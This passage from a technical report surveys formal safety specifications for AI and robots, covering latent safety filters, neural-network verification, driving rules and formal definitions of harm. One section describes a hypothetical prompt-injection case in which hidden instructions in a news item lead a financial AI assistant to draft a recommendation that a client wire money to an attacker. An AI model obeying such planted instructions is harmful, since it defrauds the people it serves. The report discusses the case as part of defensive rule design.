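Here *z*′ is the next latent state. Like the STL score for "always", *V* takes the score at the worst moment, but it assumes the robot does its best to avoid failure from now on. The unsafe region is the set of states where *V* is negative, from which the robot will fail whatever it does. A filter predicts where each proposed action would lead, and if *V* there is too low, it substitutes the action it estimates to be safest. In a simulated task with two blocks that could topple, *V* turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

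For the real arm, the team collected 1,300 recordings, including 1,000 of random movements and 150 of deliberate spills. They then tested the filter on a controller trained to lift the bag by the wrong end. The controller spilled candy in 73.4% of 15 runs without the filter and 26.4% with it. In three of the four remaining failures, only one Skittle fell out. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues say their method has no formal assurance, since the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

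A world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome for a situation absent from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of two forbidden areas. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. They therefore train several predictors and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure in itself. They set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to limit how often a rule errs. Because the held-out data contain only familiar situations, the guarantee limits false alarms but not how many unfamiliar dangers the filter misses.

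The sensors may also fail to capture what the specification constrains. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with the rule that the wax must not exceed 72°C. A filter whose model had learned from colour images failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also had an infrared camera never failed. Classical control would treat temperature as a variable with an uncertain value, but the learned model may have no variable for it, which Kim and colleagues call an "unknown unknown".

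Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this. A classifier using the colour images labelled 87% of the wax states correctly, yet the researchers estimated that the images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the state was safe, compared with 80% for infrared images. The team also trained a model with both cameras, then ran it with colour images alone, which made the robot safer but more cautious.

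Even if the danger is visible, the encoder may discard it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, built a simulated maze in which a ball had to avoid a block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that were identical except for the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. They compared three filters:

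| Where the safety labels enter | Pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier added to the finished world model | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The training of the world model itself | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

All three filters were statistically guaranteed to accept a dangerous action with a probability of at most 2%. The guarantee averages over all dangers, and most evidently didn't depend on seeing the block. The first filter could therefore accept about 2% of dangers overall while accepting 15% of those the block caused. Mootz and colleagues tested one maze and one world model, and their guarantee covers the random actions in their data, not those a planner would choose.

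A filter normally has one fixed failure condition. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user change the condition while the robot is running by supplying a picture of the situation to avoid, so the filter doesn't need retraining for each new rule. But a picture of candy on a wooden table doesn't show whether the user objects to the mess or to the candy being on that table, so somebody still has to check how the filter generalises from it.

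### When the model's concepts change

A learned predicate depends on the model it was trained with. If the hospital retrains the encoder, the numbers in the latent state take on new meanings, and the old classifier may mark the wrong states as spills. Peter de Blanc described the general problem in "Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems" (2011). An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, which he calls its ontology. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined.

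Suppose the old model of a corridor puts each person on one floor tile, and the rule forbids the robot from entering that tile. A new model tracks whole bodies, so a fallen patient can cover three tiles. The old rule doesn't determine which of the three the robot must avoid.

De Blanc proposes looking for a mapping between the states of the two models that preserves, as nearly as possible, how actions change the state. Each new state then takes its value from the old states it corresponds to. However, even a mapping that preserves everything needed for prediction can lose something that matters to people. In the corridor, the best mapping for predicting movement might place the patient on the tile under their torso, and the translated rule would then let the robot drive over their hand.

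John Wentworth's "The Pointers Problem" (2020) describes a related difficulty. People care about things in their own models of the world, such as whether a friend is happy, rather than raw observations or arrangements of atoms. An AI system's model may contain nothing that corresponds to these things, and some of them may not exist, as when someone cares about the wishes of a ghost. It is then unclear what it would mean for the system to respect what the person cares about.

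Wentworth's own answer is that many concepts may be natural, meaning that different minds modelling the same world would arrive at them. He and David Lorell gave conditions for this in "Natural Latents" (2025). Roughly, a concept must account for what the parts of a system have in common, and it must be recoverable from the remaining parts if any one is missing. If two models make the same predictions and a concept in one of them meets these conditions, the other model's concepts determine its value. The temperature of a gas probably meets them, since it can be estimated from almost any portion of the gas. Harm and consent may not, because a single hidden fact, such as an allergy, can change whether someone was harmed.

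### Levels of world model

How easily people can find and check a variable depends on the kind of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples are again this report's own.

| Level | World model | Example for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | A controller that learned from recordings of corridors |
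| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, which people test by checking how much credence it gives to models made by humans | A learned model that should give weight to published data on walking speeds |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Engineers check every assumption about brakes, sensors and people |
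| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A braking model that provably allows for everything mechanics permits |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The controller never outputs a speed above 1 m/s |

The latent world models above are at Level 1. A Level 5 rule can only restrict the system's outputs, because any output would injure someone in some possible world. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for many rules at Level 4. For example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn from observation. Dalrymple and colleagues expect systems to mix levels, with stronger models for sensors and weaker ones for social behaviour.

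### Uncertainty about the model

A verifier can allow for two kinds of uncertainty about the model. Bayesian uncertainty assigns a probability to each candidate model, while Knightian uncertainty lists the candidates without probabilities. Suppose engineers have two models of how patients walk, and the yearly risk of a collision is one in a million under model A and 100 in a million under model B. If they give A a probability of 90%, the average risk is about 11 in a million. If they have no basis for assigning probabilities, the verifier has to assume the worst case of 100 in a million.

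The average depends on how accurate the probabilities are, and both figures are wrong if neither model is close to the truth. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the Knightian way, by listing the behaviours each person might show and checking the specification against all of them. A longer list makes the guarantee more robust, but if the list includes people sprinting into the robot from any direction, the robot may have no safe way to move.

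In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) adjust the list as the robot runs. Their filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation, uses the errors to form a set of plausible deviations, and evaluates safety under the worst of them. The robot therefore becomes more cautious when its model's recent predictions have been wrong.

Uncertainty also builds up over time, so Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, (1 − ε)ⁿ, falls as the number of steps *n* grows. If the error rate ε is at most 0.001 per step, a proof covering 100 steps justifies about 90.5% confidence.

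This bound is very demanding for rare accidents. For the one-in-a-million yearly limit on the hospital robot, with one step per second, ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ even if the model predicted no risk. Engineers would need roughly three million years of operation without an error to support that figure with 95% confidence from observation alone.

The bound is pessimistic because most wrong predictions don't hurt anyone. A model that predicts a range of braking distances will be wrong less often than one that predicts an exact figure. Ammann plans tools that check at run time whether observations still fit the model. These could let the robot stop when they don't fit, but they help only if the mismatch shows up before the accident.

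### Is the world too complex to model?

One objection to this approach is that the world is too complex, and sometimes too chaotic, for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

They argue that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This is right if the uncertainty is estimated honestly, but the guarantee may then be too weak to justify using the system.

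Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this ability would show that accurate models are possible. But carrying out a plan requires predicting only one course of events, whereas a safety proof has to cover every course the system might take. People might also be unable to read the system's accurate model, which brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

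Finally, they reply that if no model is good enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nothing else can ensure it either, because other methods also rely on assumptions. This is a fair answer to someone who claims that another method gives equally strong guarantees. It is less persuasive to someone who would accept a weaker assurance, such as keeping the robot too slow and light to injure anyone seriously. That requires a few facts about force and the human body, but no prediction of where people will walk.

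## How far do hand-written rules go?

Experts have written formal safety rules by hand for aircraft, cars and software agents. The most closely studied set is for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5° per second) or strongly (3° per second), or reports that they are clear of conflict. The designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. Each network uses five measurements to score the five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

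Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts continuous inputs, so a dangerous output could lie between any two tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties that the networks should have and built a tool to prove or refute them. The third property covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

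1500 ≤ *d* ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, *v*_own ≥ 980, *v*_int ≥ 960 ⇒ "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

Here *d* is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the intruder in radians, ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own (π would be exactly opposite), and the speeds are in feet per second.

Reluplex looks for an input that meets the conditions on the left and breaks the one on the right. This is hard because each of a network's 300 units either passes its input on or outputs zero, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex saves work by considering both cases for a unit only when necessary. After about eight hours of computing in total, it had found no violation of the third property in any of the 42 networks the property applied to.

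Two of the ten properties failed. Property 8 requires that when the aircraft are far apart in height and the last advisory was "weak left", the network either repeats that advisory or reports "clear of conflict". The tool found an input where the network did neither and disagreed with the original table, so the developers planned to retrain it. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged this acceptable and rejected the rule, because the networks tend strongly to repeat their last advisory.

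The third property is also weaker than it looks. It covers aircraft that are approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are less than a second apart. A network can satisfy the property by advising a turn in either direction, even if it is too late for any turn to help.

All ten properties concern the networks' outputs, and Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that followed the advice would avoid collisions. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) also modelled the aircraft's movements, and found collisions even when the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately and the intruder only flew straight. These were prototype networks, so the result doesn't apply to any system in service. But it shows that proving plausible properties of a network's outputs doesn't necessarily rule out the main danger.

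### What verification tools can now prove

The tools have improved greatly since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools. Three of them answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, giving 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, and took at most 116 seconds per question. Some of these questions had originally taken days. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It calculates upper and lower bounds on what each layer of a network can output, and splits the problem into cases if the bounds are too loose. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

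The contest's main track has also grown to 24 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the previous year's contest, which had 16.

The 94% figure depends heavily on which problems people submitted. On one set chosen to include difficult cases, the winner answered 38 of 60. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but the contest included only 18 questions about it, and in some of those only one pixel could change. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of images correctly.

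The tools also make mistakes. One gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A tool doesn't yet have to supply a checkable proof when it reports that a property holds, though the organisers want to require this eventually. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier to produce such a proof.

### Local robustness

Many of the contest's questions ask whether small changes to an input leave the network's label unchanged. This property is called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input *x*, for a margin δ, if for every input *x*′:

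‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ δ ⇒ label(*x*′) = label(*x*)

The expression on the left means that no number in the input changes by more than δ. For an image with δ = 1/255, each colour value can change by at most one step on its scale of 0 to 255.

Robustness to imperceptible changes became the standard property largely because it doesn't require anyone to define what the network recognises. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, but if a person has labelled one picture as a stop sign, it is safe to assume that an imperceptibly different picture shows one too. Researchers can therefore generate thousands of specifications automatically from a collection of labelled pictures. The property also addresses a known weakness, since attackers can make many networks misclassify an image by changing it slightly.

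Local robustness requires only that a network's label stay the same for images close to chosen examples. A network that labelled every image "stop sign" would meet this requirement. Testers can exclude that network by also requiring the correct label at each example, but neither requirement constrains how a network labels images unlike the examples.

The changes a rule covers can also be far smaller than those a system meets in use. In one set of contest problems about a robot's camera, typical changes are a movement of 0.01 mm or a turn of 0.00025°. A moving robot's camera will shift much further than that between two frames.

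Training a network to be robust at a larger δ can make it less accurate and its robustness harder to prove. Ladner and colleagues report on an image classifier that its developers trained to be provably robust. With δ at 2/255, it classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a tool could prove it both correct and robust on 66.0%. When the developers trained the same design for 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. If δ is large enough, some of the altered images actually show something else, and the network should change its label.

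Language is a further problem because changing a few letters can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. One set of contest problems concerns networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers generated variations of each sentence, converted each one to a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The specification requires the network to give every point in the box the same label. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't cover it. The box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, or to one with a different meaning.

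### Specifying the whole system

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry argued in "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" (2022) that engineers should start from a rule for the whole system, such as "the car never collides with anything", which needs no definition of a pedestrian in an image. Engineers can then work out what the rule requires of the image classifier.

In "Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components" (2017), Tommaso Dreossi, Alexandre Donzé and Sanjit Seshia looked for classification errors that could make a simulated emergency braking system fail. They simulated the car with a classifier that was always right, and again with one that was always wrong. If the car stopped in time in both cases, the classifier's answer made no difference, and if it crashed in both, a better classifier couldn't have helped. They then searched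 only the remaining situations, where a classification error could cause a crash. Local robustness, by contrast, treats a harmless confusion between two kinds of lorry the same as a failure to see a child.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, express the goal for emergency braking as an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. Let *S* be a set of situations that are known to be safe, and let EB(*S*) be all the situations that can result when the brakes take over in one of them. The requirement is:

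EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*

In words, braking from a safe situation always leads to another safe situation. The engineers still have to identify *S*, which requires a model of how the car and everything around it move.

Some contest problems now have this form. In one set, the researchers combined a controller, a model of the machine it controls and a safety limit into a single network. The tools had to determine whether the limit holds throughout a claimed safe set and whether the machine always stays in that set. Three tools solved all 12 problems, but the machines were simple, with two to six variables.

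A specification for the whole system still depends on a definition of a pedestrian, but that definition is now part of the world model. If the people who build the simulator include only walking adults, the car can pass every test without being tested around anyone in a wheelchair.

### A safe following distance

For cars, the best-known hand-written specification of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which came from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed it as a minimum requirement for every self-driving car. One RSS rule sets the distance a car must keep from the car ahead.

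The rule assumes the worst case, in which the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The distance then follows from school physics:

1. The rear car has speed *v*_r and takes a response time ρ to react. Until then it may even be speeding up, with acceleration *a*. It covers *v*_r ρ + ½*a*ρ² in this time and reaches a speed of *v*_r + *a*ρ.
2. It then brakes with a deceleration of at least *b*, and travels at most (*v*_r + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* before it stops.
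3. The front car has speed *v*_f and brakes with a deceleration of at most *B*, so it travels at least *v*_f² / 2*B*.

The gap at the start has to cover the difference:

*d*_min = *v*_r ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *v*_f² / 2*B*

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the rear car takes 0.5 s to respond. The rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 m before it brakes and 57.8 m while braking, and the front car covers 25 m, so the minimum distance between them is about 43 m.

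If the engineers assume that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², the same formula gives about 24 m for the same traffic. But suppose the road is wet and the rear car manages only 4 m/s², while the front car still brakes at 8 m/s². A rear car following at the required 24 m will then hit the stopped car in front at about 12 m/s (45 km/h). The proof is still valid, but it relies on the false assumption that the rear car can brake at 6 m/s².

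The response time matters just as much. Raising it from 0.5 s to 1 s increases the minimum distance from 43 m to 63 m. The formula therefore also gives a requirement for the car's perception system. A car that keeps a distance of 43 m has half a second to notice that the car ahead is braking and start braking itself.

Cautious values also cause problems. Other drivers will move into a 43 m gap, and each time they do, the car has too little room and must brake. The right values therefore depend on how people drive and how much delay they will accept, as well as on physics.

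Other researchers have been able to check the rule because it is so explicit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a formal proof that cars following the model don't collide in the direction of travel. It uses a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The method also turns the proven model into Python code while preserving the proof, and produces monitors that detect when a simulated car departs from the model.

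*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) states another condition of the guarantee: RSS would lead to zero accidents if every car followed it. A car that obeys the rules can still be hit by one that doesn't, and RSS then treats the other car as responsible. *Algorithmic Ethics* also translates part of RSS into deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions, and finds that some of its consequences are undesirable.

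### Traffic law and rules that conflict

Self-driving cars also have to obey traffic law, which lawmakers wrote for people. German law requires drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the car ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues translated this and other motorway rules in "Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic" (2020). In simplified form, their version of the distance rule is:

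G((same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬recent cut-in) → *d* ≥ *d*_safe)

The car must always keep a safe distance *d*_safe from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle has just cut in. The exception gives the car a few seconds to fall back. Without it, the car would break the law whenever another driver moved into the gap.

The translation involves legal decisions. The statute's "as a rule" leaves the exceptions unspecified, and the researchers had to choose them and set the number of seconds. The same law forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason. A court can decide what counts as compelling after hearing what happened, but anyone writing a formula has to define it in advance for every case.

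Rules can also conflict. Suppose a van blocks the lane and a solid line separates it from the oncoming lane. The car can wait behind the van indefinitely or cross the line. If the specification joins all the rules with "and", no action satisfies it, and it gives no way to choose between the violations.

"Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks" (2019) describes a method that Andrea Censi and colleagues used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule gives a trajectory a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y* does, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* breaks less badly.

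For the blocked lane, the rulebook might put "do not hit anyone" first, "make progress" second and "do not cross the solid line" third. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car should cross the line. If passing the van would mean hitting an oncoming cyclist, the car should wait, however long the delay. With a weighted sum of penalties instead, a long enough delay would outweigh the collision.

The order doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. If nobody has decided whether comfort matters more than staying in the middle of the lane, the rulebook can leave the two unranked, and some trajectories will be incomparable. A manufacturer can start with a few agreed priorities and later add more for a particular country without reversing any settled comparison.

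Strict priority causes a problem if the first rule's score is the probability of hitting someone. Every movement of the car raises that probability slightly, so the best trajectory is to stay parked. Whoever writes the rulebook therefore has to choose a threshold below which a risk counts as zero. That number can determine whether the rule is useful, as the braking assumption can in RSS.

### Rules for software agents

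Language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, have brought hand-written rules into a new field. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a small language for them. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. A rule for payments, based on an example in the paper, could be:

- When the agent is about to transfer money,
- if the amount is over £1,000,
- ask the user to confirm.

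The check runs outside the language model while the agent works, so the rule applies whatever the model has concluded.

The researchers tested *AgentSpec* on agents that write code, control household robots or drive cars. The rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous robot actions, and they made the cars comply with every traffic law in the tests. The checks took only milliseconds. These results cover only the dangers in the test sets, which are easier to handle than dangers that nobody foresaw.

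*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an unforeseen danger. A financial firm's AI assistant reads the news and drafts emails for managers to review. An attacker publishes a news item containing hidden instructions to recommend that a client immediately wire money to a certain account. The assistant puts the recommendation in a draft, a busy manager sends it, and the client pays. The payment rule above wouldn't apply, because the assistant didn't transfer any money itself.

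Kumar and Jha suggest a rule that would have prevented this: information from the news source may inform summaries, but may not produce content that recommends an action to the user. They say the system could have checked this rule mechanically, but nobody had written it down. The claim about mechanical checking seems optimistic, because a program can compare an amount with £1,000, but deciding whether a sentence recommends an action takes judgement. "Clients who moved early avoided losses" might count as a recommendation. In practice another language model would probably have to decide, and the rule would then be only as reliable as that model.

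*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check made just before a high-risk action, such as a bank transfer, takes effect. The system may carry out the action only if its exact final version fits a structured record of what the user wants, satisfies two sets of policies and has valid supporting evidence. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence blocks it. In one test, 32 processes tried to use a single authorisation at the same time, and in each of 100 trials exactly one succeeded. This shows that the software prevents the same approval from paying twice, but not that the payment was a good idea. The researchers, who work for a security company, say their method doesn't establish whether the record matches what the person intended.

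All of these rules work only if the information they check can separate wanted actions from unwanted ones, and often it can't. A user may ask an agent to pay a £900 invoice from a builder, or the agent may find a forged invoice for the same amount in the user's inbox. A rule that checks only the amount treats both payments alike. A list of approved recipients would block the forged invoice if its account were new, but it would also block the builder's first invoice.

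### Why these rules could be written by hand

Hand-written rules have worked best where a few measurements are enough to tell whether the system has followed the rule. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers, the following-distance rule uses two speeds and a gap, and the payment rule uses only an amount. The rules also drew on existing sources, such as a table of advice, the laws of motion or a statute. Each rule covered only one kind of encounter, one direction of travel or one software tool. This made failures easy to interpret. When property 2 of ACAS Xu failed, experts could see from the result that the rule was at fault.

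Dalrymple and colleagues note that harm is difficult to define in general, but that people can occasionally define it for a specific context. One example is a limit on how hard a robot arm may press.

Outside such contexts, Rueß and Burton expect gaps between what designers intend and what they specify. They attribute these partly to environments too complex and unpredictable to describe in full, and partly to machines increasingly taking over decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement. A driver who crosses a solid line to let an ambulance through uses that kind of judgement. An engineer can add an exception for ambulances, but would then need others for police directions, fallen trees and children in the road.

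Each new rule also takes scarce expertise. Kumar and Jha point out that people who know a field usually can't write formal specifications, so a nurse who knows what is dangerous on a ward needs an engineer to write the rule. The engineer then has to check the new rule against the existing ones. With 10 rules there are 45 pairs that might conflict, and with 200 there are 19,900.

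## Can harm be defined formally?

One way to avoid writing a new rule for every danger would be to define harm once and forbid it. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics does this in English: a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how to state this in a form a computer could check. One of their examples is a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

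They didn't define harm itself. The user lists conditions that matter and marks each one "dont-disturb" or "restore". Let *W*₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its orders, and *W*ⱼ the state after its *j*th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every object *x* that the condition could apply to:

*C*(*x*) is true in *W*₀ ⇒ *C*(*x*) is true in *W*ⱼ for every *j*

For the disk, *C* could be "the file is on the backup tape or still on the disk". The agent may then delete a file only after copying it to tape. It doesn't have to repair anything already wrong at the start, so these constraints can never contradict each other.

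A "restore" condition has to hold only when the agent finishes. For instance, the agent may uncompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterwards. A dont-disturb condition overrides the user's order, but the order overrides a restore condition.

The planner builds a plan one action at a time and compares each action's effects with each dont-disturb condition. If an effect could break a condition, the planner has four possible repairs:

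- **Disavow:** the effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing.
- **Confront:** the effect happens only in certain circumstances, so the planner adds the goal of preventing those circumstances.
- **Evade:** the planner satisfies the condition in another way, for example by copying the file to tape.
- **Refuse:** the planner drops the action and looks for another.

These checks are fast, but they assume that the planner knows the whole state of the world, that nothing else changes it and that every action has predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni left open how to drop those assumptions, how much of a valuable resource an agent may use up, and what to do about inaction. They considered making the agent prevent other people's mistakes too, but it might then spend all its time looking for dangers, and they guessed that users would find it extremely annoying.

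Comparing the world with its starting state also gives wrong answers about injuries. The constraint dont-disturb(the patient is uninjured) doesn't protect a patient who is already injured. And if a surgeon operates on a patient with a burst appendix, the comparison counts the scar as a new injury, even though the patient would have died without the operation.

### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. They start from an account that is common in philosophy, in which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action *ā*, such as a placebo or the standard treatment, which whoever applies the definition has to choose. If the system takes action *a* and the outcome is *y*, the harm is:

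*h*(*a*, *y*) = E[max{0, *U*(*Y*_*ā*) − *U*(*y*)}]

Here *U* is the person's utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for them, and *Y*_*ā* is the outcome the same person would have had under the default. The expected harm of an action is the average of *h* over its possible outcomes. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

Take 100 patients, of whom 50 would recover untreated, and two drugs:

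| | The 50 who would recover untreated | The 50 who would die untreated | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | All recover | 10 recover, 40 die | 60 |
| Drug B | 30 recover, 20 die | 30 recover, 20 die | 60 |

Let recovery be worth 1 and death 0, with no treatment as the default. Drug A has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.1. Drug B has an expected harm of 0.2 and an expected benefit of 0.3. Benefit minus harm is 0.1 for both drugs, which equals the improvement in the recovery rate. Richens and colleagues proved that this equality holds in general, so a system that maximises expected utility ranks A and B equally. They suggest subtracting the harm, multiplied by a factor λ, from the utility. With λ = 1, drug A scores 0.6 and drug B scores 0.4.

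As with the robot that replaced the porters' trolleys, the totals from a clinical trial don't determine the harm, which could be anything from 0 to 0.4. In the worst case, the drug kills 40 patients who would have recovered and saves all 50 who would not have. A cautious verifier with only the trial totals would have to assume a harm of 0.4 for both drugs. To tell the drugs apart, it needs a causal model of how the same patient would respond to each treatment.

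Richens and colleagues used trial data to model the effects of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. Compared with the dose that reduced symptoms most, a lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the improvement by only 2%. The harm figure depends on the model's assumptions about how each treated patient would have done without the drug, which no trial can observe.

### Objectives that ignore counterfactuals

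Richens and colleagues also proved a theorem about what they call factual objectives, which give a score *J*(*a*, *x*, *y*) that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, as an ordinary reward function does. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm.

The theorem assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. It also assumes a situation with a default action and at least two others, where the best outcome of each of these three is better for the person than the worst outcome of either of the others. Under these assumptions, for every factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes arise after which maximising that objective can lead to a strictly harmful action, even if the system retrains after the change.

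To see why, imagine a second world in which drugs A and B have swapped rows in the table. The totals are the same in both worlds, so each drug's score under a factual objective doesn't change. If A scores higher, an agent maximising that objective chooses the harmful drug in the second world, and if B scores higher, it does so in the first. If the drugs score equally, it may choose the harmful one in either world.

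The theorem shows that a bad change exists, but not that one is likely. The proof also makes the system choose between options other than the default. An objective that always favours no treatment would never cause harm by this definition, but it would save nobody. A counterfactual objective solves the problem only for a system that has the right causal model. Since the trial totals are identical in the two worlds, the system would need other evidence, such as knowledge of how each drug acts on the body.

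### Harm as a kind of causation

A simple counterfactual comparison fails in cases of pre-emption, where a second cause would have produced the same result. The philosopher Ben Bradley gives the example of Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so the comparison implies that the heart attack didn't harm him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a version in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before rebels would have killed everyone in it.

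By their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

- **H1:** The outcome is worse for the person than a default utility *d*.
- **H2:** Taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here, which comes from Halpern's earlier work. To test whether an action caused an outcome, one changes the action and may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. Write *S* for "the heart attack kills Batman", *K* for "the cannonball kills him", *C* for "the cannonball hits him" and *D* for "he dies". Then:

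*D* = *S* ∨ *K*, and *K* = *C* ∧ ¬*S*

Without the heart attack, *K* becomes true and Batman still dies. But the cannonball didn't actually kill him, so the test allows *K* to stay false. With *K* false and no heart attack, he survives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, it also harmed him.

The default utility *d* separates harming someone from failing to help them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but if the default is not to receive any, H1 fails and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin is Batman's caddie and has received new clubs every season, the default plausibly includes them, and withholding them can count as harm. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. Two people who disagree about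 whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain can express their disagreement as different choices of *d*.

The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, and its designers assume that its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take control. The car steers into a fence, which injures Bob less badly than the collision would have. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him. However, Beckers and colleagues call harm "strict" only if the alternative would not have been even worse. The collision would have been worse, so this harm is not strict. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

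### Disputes about the definitions

Bradley concluded from such puzzles that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved concepts. Beckers and colleagues reply that causal models resolve the puzzles he considered most serious, pre-emption and failing to benefit.

Richens and colleagues describe a pair of cases that is harder to resolve. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop Eve, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Both actions replace a bad outcome with a less bad one, and the cases have the same causal equations and the same ranking of outcomes. Yet the first thief seems to harm Bob, while many people would say that Alice doesn't.

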